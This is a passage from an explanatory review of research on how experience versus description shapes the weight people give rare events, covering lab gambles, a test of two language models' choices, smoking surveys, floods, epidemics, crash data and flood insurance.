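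Averaging over people can also mislead, as Aydogan and Gao (2016) explain with a simple case in *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?* Suppose everyone draws five times from an option with a 10% rare outcome, and half of them see it once while the other half never do. The average observed frequency is 10%, but half the people think the probability is 20% and the other half think it is zero. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives these probabilities weights of about 0.26 and zero, which average 0.13. A reader who is told "10%" gives it a weight of 0.17 on the same curve. The samplers therefore seem to weigh the event less than the readers, although everyone uses the same curve.

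Aydogan and Gao designed their experiment to rule this out. They first measured how much each of 89 students in Rotterdam valued different sums of money, using a method that doesn't depend on how a person weights probabilities. From this they calculated, for each gamble, the sure amount the student would value exactly as much as the gamble if they weighted probabilities accurately. A student who preferred the gamble to this amount must have overweighted the chance of the higher prize, and one who preferred the sure amount must have underweighted it. Half of the students read a description of the 20 balls in an urn. The others drew all 20 balls one by one without replacement, so sampling error was impossible.

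The readers leaned towards overweighting the 5% and 10% chances. The samplers, who drew the balls, showed no significant bias at 5% or 10% but underweighted a 20% chance. Aydogan and Gao conclude that experience weakens the usual distortion without reversing it. For the smallest probabilities, the samplers' weights were closer to the actual chances than the readers' were. However, with only 43 to 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest underweighting, and at 10% the samplers' choices leaned slightly towards underweighting.

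Cubitt and colleagues tested the possible causes separately. They assigned 198 participants in Nottingham to five groups and told all of them the prizes, so everyone knew that the rare outcome existed. One group read the probabilities. A second turned over all 40 cards in a deck, knew this was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards on the screen when choosing. These two groups had the same information, so only its form could make a difference. A third group saw the whole deck but had no record, which tested the effect of relying on memory. A fourth had the record but did not know that the 40 cards were the whole deck, which tested the effect of uncertainty about the true probabilities. The last group saw only 18 cards, which added sampling error.

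The overall gap was 9.4 points. Each change moved choices in the expected direction, but only sampling error had a statistically significant effect on its own, and only when the 18 cards contained too few of the rare ones. Cubitt and colleagues estimated that every group that had seen the full deck overweighted rare events. People without a record overweighted them less than readers did, most clearly for a prize with a probability of 2.5%. So memory may contribute to the gap, though with about 40 people per group it is hard to tell a small effect from none.

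Both experiments used only gains, so they cannot show that people would also overweight a rare loss after seeing it in its true proportion.

Klingebiel and Zhu studied a difference between description and experience that remains even when the frequencies match. Suppose a manager can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. If she knows that the chance of success is 20%, the launch is worth $2.4 million on average and is certainly the better bet. If she has instead seen one success in five launches by other firms, the true chance could well be below one in six, which would make the old product better. Assuming that all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is a 26% probability that the old product is better. Klingebiel and Zhu call this the *statistical confidence* in the choice that looks like underweighting,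 which here is keeping the old product. It is always 0 or 1 when the probabilities are stated, but between 0 and 1 when they are estimated from a sample. A manager who keeps the old product after seeing a sample may simply be allowing for that uncertainty.

Two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, compared three groups. One group drew samples, another saw the finished record of someone else's draws, and the third read the same frequencies as stated probabilities. Those who saw a record had to infer the probabilities, just like those who drew. The difference between the people who saw a record and the people who read stated probabilities made up 33% of the gap. The rest was the difference between the people who drew samples and the people who saw a record.

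They also fitted Tversky and Kahneman's curve, in which g above 1 means that people underweight small probabilities. They estimated g at 0.78 for stated probabilities, 0.94 for described samples and 1.22 for experienced ones. The last estimate suggests true underweighting after experience, which contradicts Cubitt and colleagues, but its 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 1.64, so accurate weighting remains possible. There is much stronger evidence that experience reduces the weight of rare events relative to a description than that it pushes the weight below the observed frequency.

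The dispute matters less for the largest dangers. Klingebiel and Zhu excluded every case in which a sampler had not seen both outcomes of the gamble, and Aydogan and Gao made sure that everyone saw both. The office worker has never seen an AI catastrophe, so she has no observed frequency to overweight or underweight. Her experience resembles the samples in which the rare event never appeared, and nobody disputes that people who rely only on such samples will leave the event out of their judgments.

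### Language models that learn from feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky tested whether AI systems make the same mistake when they learn from outcomes. They gave their 100-round tasks to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one version, the model chose in an ongoing chat that contained the earlier rounds. In the other, each new prompt listed all the previous choices and outcomes. They ran 40 copies of each model in each version on every task.

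The models also chose as if they underweighted rare events, in most cases more strongly than people did. They took the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 10 points in 74% to 90% of rounds, compared with 71% for people. When the rare event was a gain of 10 points, people took the gamble 28% of the time, Gemini about 15%, and GPT-4o mini 33% or 49%, depending on the version.

The round-by-round choices show that the models reached this result differently from people. Horowitz and Plonsky compared all choices with a rule of choosing whichever option paid more in the previous round. On average over the four tasks, the models' choices matched this rule 78% to 91% of the time, and people's choices matched it 67% of the time. After a large loss, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then chose it almost as often as before. Since the gamble pays more than the safe option nine times out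 of ten, a player who follows this rule will choose it about 90% of the time.

People reacted less directly. Their willingness to gamble peaked three rounds after a loss, in line with the wavy pattern Erev describes. They were also more likely to change their choice after *any* surprise. Those who had just avoided the gamble switched to it 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10 points, but only 48% of the time after seeing it win. The models did neither. If people behave this way because they are looking for patterns, as Erev argues, the models' choices showed no sign of a similar search.

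The models mostly followed the latest result, even though they could have worked out each option's average from the full history in the prompt. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that this may come from training on ordinary text, where the most recent sentence is usually the best guide to the next word. They chose the two models partly for their low running cost, and both date from 2024, so agents built on the much stronger models of late 2026 may learn quite differently.

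## Stating a probability and acting on it

If experience shrinks perceived risk, people should both state a lower probability after many harmless trials and act as if it were lower. The experiments support the claim about action much better than the claim about stated probability. When people learn about a rare event from experience, their estimates of its probability are usually about right or too high.

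### Estimating and choosing in the same task

Barron and Yechiam had 24 students at the Technion choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. After each choice, the students saw the outcomes of both options. Everyone saw the same sequence, with exactly 15 large losses, which ruled out sampling error. In the last 50 rounds, the students also stated the probability of the 20-point loss in the next round.

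On average, the students estimated the probability of the gamble's loss at 27%. At that rate, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points per round, so the certain loss of 3 would be clearly better. Yet they gambled in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the probability and preferred the gamble.

Ten of the 15 losses in the sequence came in the first 50 rounds, which could have raised the students' estimates. But Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern when a computer drew the outcomes at random. They gave 40 students 400 choices between a certain loss of 1.3 points and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 3 points and an 85% chance of losing 1. (For half of them, every payoff was 4 points higher, so no outcome was a loss.) In the last 200 rounds, the students estimated the chance of the worse outcome at 22% and took the gamble 81% of the time, and half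 showed both errors.

To test whether people overestimate rare losses because losses stick in the memory, Barron and Yechiam gave another 20 students a choice between a certain gain of 2.7 points and a 15% chance of winning 18. The students put the chance of winning at 21%, but took the gamble in only 23% of the later rounds. All 20 overestimated the chance of winning but underweighted it in their choices.

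Studies of free sampling show a similar but less dramatic pattern. In two that Barron and Yechiam mention, by Hau and colleagues and by Ungemach and colleagues, people's estimates were close to the truth, but their choices still suggested underweighting.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested the claim about choices differently. Because people vary in how much they like risk, they first found a pair of described gambles that each of 121 students in Boston valued equally, such as a 10% chance of $40 and a 90% chance of some smaller sum. The students then chose between almost the same two gambles. Some read a description, while others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes and could keep count with pencil and paper. Those who read the description chose the gamble with the rare, larger prize 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those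 who drew the balls. Since the second group saw every ball and could keep count, neither sampling error nor poor memory explains the difference well. But the gambles were matched using descriptions, so the result shows only that the rare prize had less weight after experience than after description. It doesn't show that its weight fell below 10%.

Barron and Ursino also reanalysed Barron and Erev's data after excluding the people who had seen the rare event much more or less often than expected, about half of the participants. Choices did not change significantly in four of the six problems, and in the other two, participants still mostly chose the worse option. Barron and Ursino's remaining experiment matches Barron and Yechiam's first experiment in its number of students (24), sequence of losses and results, so it should not count as a separate replication.

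### Right after the event

In Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, the students became more cautious immediately after a large loss. Over all 100 rounds, they gambled 56% of the time after a loss and 77% after a harmless round. But they thought another loss was less likely, with an average estimate of 18% after a loss and 28% after a harmless round. Barron and Yechiam call this the *contingent recency effect*. A recent event makes people act as if it were more likely to happen again, but lowers the probability they state.

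The lower estimates resemble the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a chance event is less likely because it has just happened. Over the whole sequence, a large loss followed 3 of the 15 losses and 12 of the 84 harmless rounds, which does not support that belief. But in the last 50 rounds, no loss came directly after another, so a student who paid attention only to those rounds had some reason to believe it.

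The effect explains only a small part of the mismatch. Even right after a loss, the students' estimates were above 15%, and in the last 50 rounds they gambled 74% of the time. The effect was also weak in the experiment with 40 students, where a bad outcome lowered gambling by 5 percentage points and estimates by 4. Only 11 of those students showed both changes, and five showed the reverse. When the rare event was a prize, estimates did not fall after it.

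Barron and Yechiam looked for the same effect in people's reactions to terrorism. Between the end of September 2000 and the end of August 2002, suicide bombers struck in Israel on 71 of 700 days. In the summer of 2002, 43 students rated how cautious they were on the day after a fatal bombing, and another 42 rated the chance of a further attack on such a day. Both groups used a scale from 1 (much less than usual) to 5 (much more than usual). Caution averaged 3.56 after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. But students rated the chance of another attack lower after a fatal attack, at an average of 2.21, than after a day without one, at 3.52. Attacks were actually almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, although with so few attacks this could be a coincidence.

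This study cannot show overestimation, because nobody gave a number comparable with the true rate. The students were also recalling their reactions, and one group rated their caution while another rated the chance of an attack. Caution also doesn't have to rest on a probability. Welch and his co-authors argue that emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from people's judgment of it and then drive what they do. A student still shaken by yesterday's bombing might have avoided the bus even if she thought the next attack was weeks away.

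### Accurate descriptions and payment for accuracy

If people overestimate a rare event because they don't know its probability, telling them should help. Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues tested this in *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation of rare events* (2017). They gave 80 students in Sydney the same two options, a certain loss of 3 or a 15% chance of losing 20. Each student chose 120 times and gave estimates in the last 80 rounds. Half of the students could see the correct probabilities on the screen throughout.

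In another experiment, Liang and colleagues varied how 132 students could earn money. One group earned money only through its choices, and another through both choices and accurate estimates. The last group made no choices. It watched the outcomes of both options and earned money only through accurate estimates.

| Group | Average estimate (true value 15%) | Rounds in which they gambled |
|---|---|---|
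| No description | 30% | 70% |
| Correct description on screen | 28% | 71% |
| Paid for choices | 33% | 72% |
| Paid for choices and estimates | 26% | 76% |
| Paid for estimates only | 16% | No choices |

The description made almost no difference to either measure. Students who could read "15%" on the screen gave an average answer of 28%, so ignorance of the long-run rate cannot explain their answers unless they distrusted the screen. The description did change how students reacted to a loss. Those without it gambled less often after a loss than after a harmless round (60% against 72%), while those with it gambled about equally often after either (70% and 71%).

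Payment for accuracy worked better. But the group with the most accurate estimates differed from the others both in having an incentive to be accurate and in having no choices to make. Liang and colleagues think that the prospect of losing points draws attention away from the probabilities. Alternatively, the payment rule may have made the question clearer. It penalised people for every percentage point by which they missed the correct probability, which implies that there is one fixed probability to find, whereas a question about "the next round" does not.

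### Do the estimates contradict the choices?

Some of the overestimation probably comes from the answer scale. A person who should say 15% can err upwards by 85 points but downwards by only 15, so careless answers raise the average. Suppose that a share x of the answers are random, with an average of 50%, and the rest are correct. The overall average is then

15(1 − x) + 50x

This reaches 27%, the average in Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, when x is about 0.34, so about a third of the answers would have to be random, which is a lot. But people who type 50% because they have no idea would have the same effect, and Liang and colleagues noticed that answers clustered around 0% and 50%.

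An estimate above the observed frequency can also be prudent. As *What are we weighting for?* (2020) explains, a limited record leaves more relative uncertainty about rare events than about common ones, and a cautious person may raise the estimate to allow for that. But the increase should be small for someone who has seen 15 losses in 100 rounds. If every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate would be 16/102, or 15.7%.

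Errors on the scale can explain high estimates but not the preference for the gamble. Barron and Yechiam explain that preference with the idea that people consult only a few past outcomes when they choose. On their account, judgment and choice are separate processes with separate errors. In *Noisy retrieval models of over- and undersensitivity to rare events*, Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev similarly argue that opposite reactions to rare events can come from two different sources of error and so need not be inconsistent.

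Szollosi and colleagues, some of whom ran the Sydney experiments, offer a simpler explanation. They think most participants try to predict each round and choose whatever would pay best if the prediction were right. Suppose a player believes that the loss of 20 follows a pattern. In 80 of 100 rounds, she thinks it isn't due, puts its chance at 5% and gambles. In the other 20, she thinks it is due, puts its chance at 90% and takes the certain loss. The gamble is worth taking whenever the chance is below 3/20, or 15%, so each choice fits her estimate at the time. Yet her average estimate is 22%, and she gambles 80% of the time. A researcher who looks only at the averages will conclude that she overestimates the chance of the loss and underweights it in her choices.

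To test this explanation, Szollosi and colleagues reanalysed the Sydney data and ran a new experiment with 240 students. Estimates and choices moved together over the rounds after a rare event. Of the 372 students in the two larger experiments, 77% gave estimates that rose, or rose and then fell, as time passed since the last rare event. Most students (83%) were less likely to gamble when they had just stated a higher probability. In the new experiment, students who were paid for accurate estimates as well as for choices gave lower estimates and gambled more. This suggests that judgment and choice are not entirely separate, because paying for accurate estimates also changed the students' choices.

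The students also seem to have known roughly how common the event was. Each had seen it in 18 of 120 rounds, or 15%. When Szollosi and colleagues asked at the end how often it had appeared, the average answers in the three payment groups were between 14.6 and 15.5 times, or 12% to 13% of rounds. Individual answers varied widely, but the averages were slightly too low, while the same students' estimates for the next round had been too high on average. They apparently treated how often the event had happened and whether it would happen next as different questions, and most of their choices depended on what they expected next.

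This explains much of the paradox, but not all of it. A student who says 25% when she gambles and 60% when she doesn't is gambling when she thinks a loss is less likely, but 25% is still too high to justify the gamble. Barron and Yechiam had also found that people with higher estimates gambled less, but they did not think this removed the conflict. Behavior in the round right after a loss is also hard to explain. Liang and colleagues found that students who were paid only for their choices gave lower estimates in that round and also gambled less, although someone who thinks a loss has become less likely should gamble more.

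In all of these experiments, people had seen the rare event many times before they estimated its probability. The results therefore do not rule out that a person who has never seen such an event will state a lower probability after each year without one.

### Surveys of people with experience

Surveys seem to support the claim that experience lowers stated probabilities. Halpern-Felsher, Millstein and colleagues (2001), in *The role of behavioral experience in judging risks*, asked 577 people aged 10 to 30 about natural hazards and risky behaviour. Those who had been through a natural disaster or engaged in a risky behaviour rated their own chance of harm from it lower than people without that experience rated theirs.

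They asked conditional questions, such as how likely a person would be to get lung cancer *if* she smoked. Smokers are more likely to get lung cancer, so without the condition, a smoker may rate her own risk higher than a non-smoker rates his, even if she thinks smoking is safer than he does.

But the surveys measured experience and judgment at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Years without illness may have made smoking seem safe to smokers, or people who already thought it safe may have been more likely to start. Song, Morrell and colleagues followed 395 high school students for two years and found evidence for the second explanation (*Perceptions of smoking-related risks and benefits as predictors of adolescent smoking initiation*, 2009). According to Reuters Health, students who thought the health risks fairly low, or the social benefits fairly high, were about three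 times as likely as their peers to start smoking.

A third factor could also influence both perceived risk and behavior. *Predicting cigarette use initiation and dependence in adolescence* followed teenagers over time and found that perceived risk did not directly predict smoking after controlling for their feelings about cigarettes. A teenager who likes smoking may both smoke more and think it less dangerous.

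Self-selection is a weaker explanation for natural disasters because people don't choose whether one happens. They do choose whether to stay in an earthquake zone, though, and those who were hurt or frightened may have left. People who came through unharmed may also have learned something true, such as that their house is sturdy. Similarly, *Risks Seem Low While Climbing High*, a study of indoor climbing, found that less experienced climbers perceived more risk, but it could not determine whose perception was accurate.

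People who give a lower estimate of a risk are not necessarily underestimating it. Halpern-Felsher, Ramos and Cornell (2007), in *Adolescents' and Young Adults' Perceptions of Tobacco Use*, review a survey of 14- to 22-year-olds in which 70% of smokers and 79% of non-smokers overestimated the risk of lung cancer. They also report that people who have suffered a harm tend to rate it as more likely than others do, so we should expect experience to lower perceived risk only when it has been uneventful.

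Even the direction of the link between perceived risk and risk-taking can depend on how the question is worded. Mills, Reyna and Estrada (2007), in *Explaining Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk Taking*, gave 596 adolescents several measures of perceived risk. On questions that asked for specific memories and numbers, those who took more risks also reported higher risk. *A Fuzzy-Trace Theory Account of Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk-Taking*, a later study of vaccination, found the same, and also found that the link reversed when people were asked for their overall impression of the danger. Remembering close calls may lead people to give a higher number, while a general sense that something is dangerous may keep them from doing it.

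### Measuring both for a real risk

To show that uneventful experience lowers stated probabilities, researchers would need to ask the same people before and after it, and preferably assign the experience at random. The question would have to name the event, the period and the person at risk, and make clear whether it concerns the next occasion or the long-run rate. The scale would have to allow answers such as 1 in 10,000, because whole percentages are too coarse to record a change between tiny probabilities. A drop in the answers would show that people had changed their minds, but researchers would need to know the true probability to tell whether people now underestimated the risk.

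To test whether people act on the probabilities they state, researchers need a precaution with a known cost and benefit. Suppose the office worker lets an AI agent pay her bills, a serious mistake would cost her $2,000, and checking each payment takes time she values at $10 a month. If checking would catch every such mistake, it is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 0.5% a month. If she puts the chance at 2% but doesn't check, she gives the risk less weight than her own estimate implies. But if she stops checking only after a year without a serious mistake, she may also have learned that checking takes longer than she expected. Researchers would have to keep the cost of checking constant or measure it.

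The office worker cannot avoid an AI catastrophe by giving up her chatbot, so her decision to keep using it reveals little about how much weight she gives that danger. Researchers could instead ask her to choose how much tax she would pay for safety research, or how long she would wait for a better model so that others could test it. Those choices would also depend on whether she trusts the people spending the money and doing the tests.

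## Real hazards: caution that fades and fear after a disaster

The students in these experiments could lose a few dollars at most, but people also live with dangers that could kill or ruin them. Nearly 800,000 people live in the "red zone" of Mount Vesuvius, near Naples. Hertwig and Wulff recount that neither volcanologists' warnings nor offers of money to move have persuaded them to leave. The volcano last erupted in March 1944, so most of them have never seen an eruption.

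Hertwig and Wulff use Laplace's rule of succession to illustrate what people might learn from such a quiet record. After n quiet days, the rule puts the probability of another quiet day at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is above 0.999 for someone who has lived there for 20 years. But the same reasoning gives nearly a 5% chance of an eruption within the next year, which is too high to reassure someone deciding whether to move.

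The residents' calm fits the laboratory pattern but is weak evidence for it, because someone could fear the volcano a great deal and still stay. Leaving means giving up a home, a job and neighbours, and the cash on offer may not make up for that.

### Radios and rivers

Car theft is a better test, because the same people first paid for protection and then stopped using it. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel chose a more expensive radio with a front panel they could detach to deter thieves. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) describes a study by Yechiam and colleagues which found that most of these buyers had stopped detaching the panel after only two weeks. They chose the radio before they had any experience with it, but decided whether to detach the panel every time they parked.

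Car owners learn almost nothing about the risk of theft from two weeks without one. If one car in 50 lost its radio each year, more than 99.9% of owners would have no theft in a two-week period. But the owners had learned what a nuisance it is to carry a radio panel around, and some may have stopped for that reason, without changing their view of the danger.

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They compared the heights above the nearest watercourse of 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before each flood or the 50 years after it. In the first 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements on higher ground than before, but in the next 25 years they returned to roughly the earlier height.

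The data concern new settlements, so they don't show that anyone moved back towards the river, although Hertwig and Wulff describe the finding that way. Many of the founders in the second period would have been too young to remember the flood, so the study doesn't show that individuals became less afraid. It suggests that people who had only heard about a flood took it less seriously than people who had lived through one, which is how Fanta and colleagues interpret it.

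The evidence has other problems. The height rose even more in the rest of the country, the intended comparison. Fanta and colleagues think this is because many of the floods struck there too, but something else could have led people to build higher in both areas. For 252 settlements, they could also check whether the site lay inside the zone that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. Overall, the share inside the zone was not significantly lower after floods than before them, although a difference emerged in later centuries. People also needed water every day and ran short of safe land as the population grew, so someone who remembered the flood well might still have built by the river.

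*The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, a modelling study of Dresden, estimated that flood awareness there halves in about 17 years, longer than the 7 to 10 years estimated in earlier literature. It still put awareness close to zero by 2002, when the city had its first flood in more than 50 years. Physical reminders may help people remember floods. Of 16 European floods in 1342 and 1343, only one survived in public memory, and *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* suggests that this may be because local authorities marked its height on well-known buildings.

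### Epidemics

During an epidemic, people have many chances a day to take a small risk, and most of those risks cause no harm. In *Complacency, panic, and the value of gentle rule enforcement in addressing pandemics*, Erev, Plonsky and Roth (2020) argue that people react in two contradictory ways, with panic and with the belief that "it won't happen to me". In an interview quoted in *Panic and Complacency* (2020), Erev said that nearly everyone overreacts somewhat at first, and that a little experience then reverses this in most people. He estimated that 10% to 30% keep overreacting, depending on the situation.

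*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (2020) reports a game that imitates this situation. Online workers in groups of four made 60 choices between two buttons, with all the payoffs described on the screen. The "reckless" button (players saw only a letter, not this name) paid 1 point but had a 2% chance of losing 60, for an average loss of 0.22. The "responsible" button paid 0 for certain if nobody in the group chose the reckless one, but also carried a 2% chance of losing 60 if anyone did. Players chose the responsible button only 9% of the time.

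This does not yet show that they underweighted the rare loss. Once one player is reckless, the others lose an average of 1.2 points by being responsible and only 0.22 by being reckless, so a player who distrusts the others should be reckless too. A second version removed that reason by protecting responsible players from everyone else's choices, and the responsible share was again 9%. In a third version, players lost an extra 1.2 points for every reckless choice, and the responsible share rose to 85%.

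The penalty also made recklessness much less rewarding on average, which could explain why it worked. To test this, a follow-up gave reckless players the penalty 95% of the time and a 24-point bonus the other 5%, which made recklessness slightly more rewarding on average than it had been without the scheme. Players still made the responsible choice 60% of the time, so they seem to have responded to what usually happened rather than to the average.

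It is less clear that they learned this from experience. In the version with protection, only 15% chose the responsible button in the first round, before anyone had seen an outcome. The others had read about a 2% chance of a heavy loss and ignored it from the start, although people who choose from description usually overweight such a loss. Experience could therefore have reduced caution only slightly.

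Plonsky and colleagues added a third button to the original game, to represent a health app. It usually paid 2 points, slightly more than the reckless choice, but it sometimes lost 19, and it was never the best choice on average. Players used it 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell from 91% to 16%. (The 91% comes from the same players as the 9% above, but Plonsky and colleagues also repeated that version and confirmed the main results.) They then tried the idea in a nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic. When a contact-tracing app also began to save employees a little time each day, its use more than tripled and stayed high for at least four weeks, without employees needing to become more afraid of the virus.

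For the same reason, falling compliance in a real epidemic is a poor measure of falling fear. *The UK COVID-19 Response* lists several other possible causes, including fatigue and the urge to do the opposite of what one is told. *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance* reports that early in the pandemic, motivation affected compliance more than how large people thought the risk was. *Changes in social mixing and attitudes and practices to precautionary measures* reports that people in six communities in Sudan told interviewers they had become less careful in the third wave because the news and awareness campaigns were covering the disease less. These people were also going on more and more outings without harm, so either that experience or the fading warnings could have made them relax.

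Support for vaccination can weaken in a similar way. Because vaccines have worked, few parents have ever seen measles, and Hertwig and Wulff suggest that some may conclude the disease is nothing to worry about. They point to the 364,808 measles cases recorded worldwide in the first half of 2019, the most since 2006, but they also blame websites that dwell on rare side effects.

### The hot-stove effect

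When a disaster does happen, experience can have the opposite effect. Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid and will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. The *hot-stove effect*, which Denrell and March described in 2001, is the tendency to stop trying something after one bad result, which leaves no later trials to correct the impression.

This can happen to someone who never panics and weighs every outcome correctly. Suppose an option gains 2 points nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 10, for an average gain of 0.8, and the alternative is a certain 0. A person tries the option repeatedly and gives it up for good as soon as its average result falls below zero. A loss on any of the first five tries is enough, since even four gains add up to only 8 points. The chance of at least one loss in five tries is

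1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

So at least 41% of people will abandon a good option. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because someone who starts out lucky with a bad option keeps using it and eventually learns that it is bad. If the office worker gave up her chatbot after one serious error, she would never learn whether such errors were common.

The effect is weaker when people still see the results of the option they stopped choosing. In an experiment with feedback on both options, a person who has switched to the safe button still sees the other button's results improve. The effect is also weaker when people cannot stop. Hertwig and Wulff note that caution after a harmful event can be temporary, especially when people have to keep doing what hurt them.

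Driving is an example of caution that fades. O'Brien, Bible and colleagues (2017), in *Do Young Drivers Become Safer After Being Involved in a Collision?*, used data from accelerometers and cameras in the cars of 254 drivers aged 16 and 17 to count events such as hard stops and sharp turns per 1,000 miles. Among the 41 who had a severe collision, the rate dropped in the first month afterwards, stayed at that level in the second and rose significantly in the third. Drivers without a collision showed no such changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Drive More Safely in the Months After a Crash* reports that the initial drop was about 34% and that the later rate was still lower than before the crash.

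The rebound is consistent with safe trips gradually outweighing the crash, but the crashes were not randomly assigned, so other factors could explain the changes in driving. Teenagers are most likely to crash during an unusually reckless spell, which would tend to end even without a crash. Parents may also have limited a teenager's driving for a few weeks and then relented. The timing of the rebound is uncertain because the data include only 41 crashes, and O'Brien has called for replication with other data.

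O'Brien and colleagues did at least observe the same drivers before and after a crash. *Factors associated with risky driving behaviors for road traffic crashes* reports a survey of professional drivers in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, in which those who had crashed in the previous year were 2.9 times more likely to drive riskily. This seems to show the reverse, but as with the surveys of smokers, the cause may run the other way, since reckless people crash more often. The American teenagers who crashed had also driven more riskily than the others beforehand.

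### Memories of hard times

Caution can last far longer than two months. Malmendier and Nagel (2011) called people who grew up in the Great Depression "Depression babies". According to Hertwig and Wulff's summary of their work, people who have lived through such economic shocks take fewer financial risks afterwards. This evidence is observational too. A depression also changes people's savings, job prospects and trust in banks, and those effects are hard to separate from the memory of losing money.

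The hot-stove effect only partly explains this caution, because someone who has sold all her shares can still read in the newspaper that prices have recovered. Another explanation, from experiments, is that people who have experienced an extremely bad outcome may give it disproportionate weight in later choices. Hertwig and Wulff also cite evidence that memory favours extreme events.

This is compatible with the idea that people consult only a few past cases. The machine operator in the earlier example, who thinks back to five random uses, will almost always miss a disaster that happened once in 1,000 uses. But if the disaster is 100 times as memorable as any ordinary use (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that any one use she recalls is the disaster rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11, and she will think of it in 38% of her decisions. Relying on a few remembered cases can therefore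 lead people either to neglect a disaster or to dread it, depending on how strong an impression it left.

*The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments with real stock-market data in which returns that participants had experienced affected their investments more than returns they had read about. But Olschewski and colleagues also note that real investors seem to like shares with a small chance of a very high return, whereas people who learn from experience in the laboratory usually avoid such gambles. They suggest that this may be because investors also learn from statistics and from one another.

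### Buying insurance after the flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched large regional floods in the United States with flood-insurance policies across the country. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood and then declined steadily to its old level. The price of this insurance, which a government programme provides, tends not to change much after a flood, so, as the American Economic Association (2016) explains, changes in demand can reveal changes in how people see the risk.

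A flood is evidence about flood risk, so some increase in insurance purchases makes sense, but the later decline suggests forgetting. Suppose a town has had 49 years without a flood and then has one. If a homeowner initially considered every flood rate equally plausible, their estimated chance of a flood the next year would rise from 1/51 to 2/52, or from 2.0% to 3.8%. If they remembered the whole record, it would take another 50 years without a flood for their estimate to return to 2.0%. Gallagher found that the purchases were most consistent with people updating their beliefs sensibly but forgetting past floods or having incomplete information about them. In a summary of the work, Gallagher (2014) noted that homeowners make little use of information from many years ago, even though detailed risk maps contain it.

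Flood insurance purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with flooded ones, by a third as much as in the flooded communities. News coverage is the obvious explanation, though some buyers presumably had friends or relatives in the flooded towns. Part of the increase in the flooded communities may reflect a rule that people who accept federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance, but that rule is unlikely to explain the purchases in towns that stayed dry.

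Nor does a jump in purchases prove that people now overweight the danger. Most of them may have had too little insurance to begin with. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* cites a government estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017, had flood insurance. In the week the storm hit, Texans searched for "flood insurance" more than 30 times as often as the week before, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Way We Process Risks Can Keep Us in Harm's Way* (2018), when a policy could no longer help them. Fear after a disaster may bring such people closer to the right level of caution, at least for a while. (Some of the uninsured may have been counting on government aid, which would make their choice less careless than it looks.)

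### Why climate change did not frighten people

In 2006, the psychologist Elke Weber used the distinction between description and experience to explain why global warming "does not scare us (yet)", in the words of her paper's title. Most people knew about it from scientists and the news, while their own lives had given them little cause for alarm. Her argument implies that years of ordinary weather influenced people more than the warnings did, and therefore that people don't always overweight the dangers they read about.

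The "yet" implies that as more people go through floods and record heat, they should become more worried and do more about climate change. The evidence since then is mixed. Olschewski and colleagues cite several studies in which personal experience did not always change what people did. In one, being flooded affected how people responded to climate change only if they attributed the flood to it. A gambler who loses 32 points knows which button caused the loss, but a flooded homeowner has to decide whether to blame the climate, a blocked drain or bad luck. This is even harder because the consequences of today's decisions may arrive decades later.

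Political loyalties also influence beliefs about the climate. *Climate Risk Perceptions and Demand for Flood Insurance* uses the shift in Americans' beliefs about global warming that came with growing partisan division after the 2016 election. The election did not change the weather people experienced. Weber's explanation remains plausible, but only as part of the reason early warnings had little effect, and it does not guarantee that people will become alarmed once the damage reaches them.

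### When experience lowers or raises the weight

How people react to a danger depends most on whether they have experienced it. Between 1984 and March 2020, North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests, and Hertwig and Wulff describe South Koreans as largely indifferent to them. But when COVID-19 arrived, South Koreans reacted faster and more forcefully than most other populations. They had been through an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, which the authorities had handled badly. The government may simply have been better prepared the second time, but the contrast is what one would expect if people give less weight to threats that come to nothing and more to those that have done harm.

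The weight people give an event also depends on how recently it happened, but the rate of decline differs between field studies. Risky driving began to return after two months, while Czech builders kept to higher ground for about 25 years. The difference may be due to severity, or the number of safe occasions may matter more than the time that has passed. A teenager who makes two trips a day makes about 120 in two months, whereas a village on the Vltava may have only a few dozen spring thaws in a generation. None of these studies tested the second explanation.

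Finally, how long caution lasts depends on whether people remain exposed to the hazard. People who have to keep driving or living by the river accumulate safe experiences that weaken their caution, even if the danger hasn't declined. Those who can avoid the hazard stay cautious, but they lose the chance to learn whether their caution was excessive.

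## Warnings before and after safe experience

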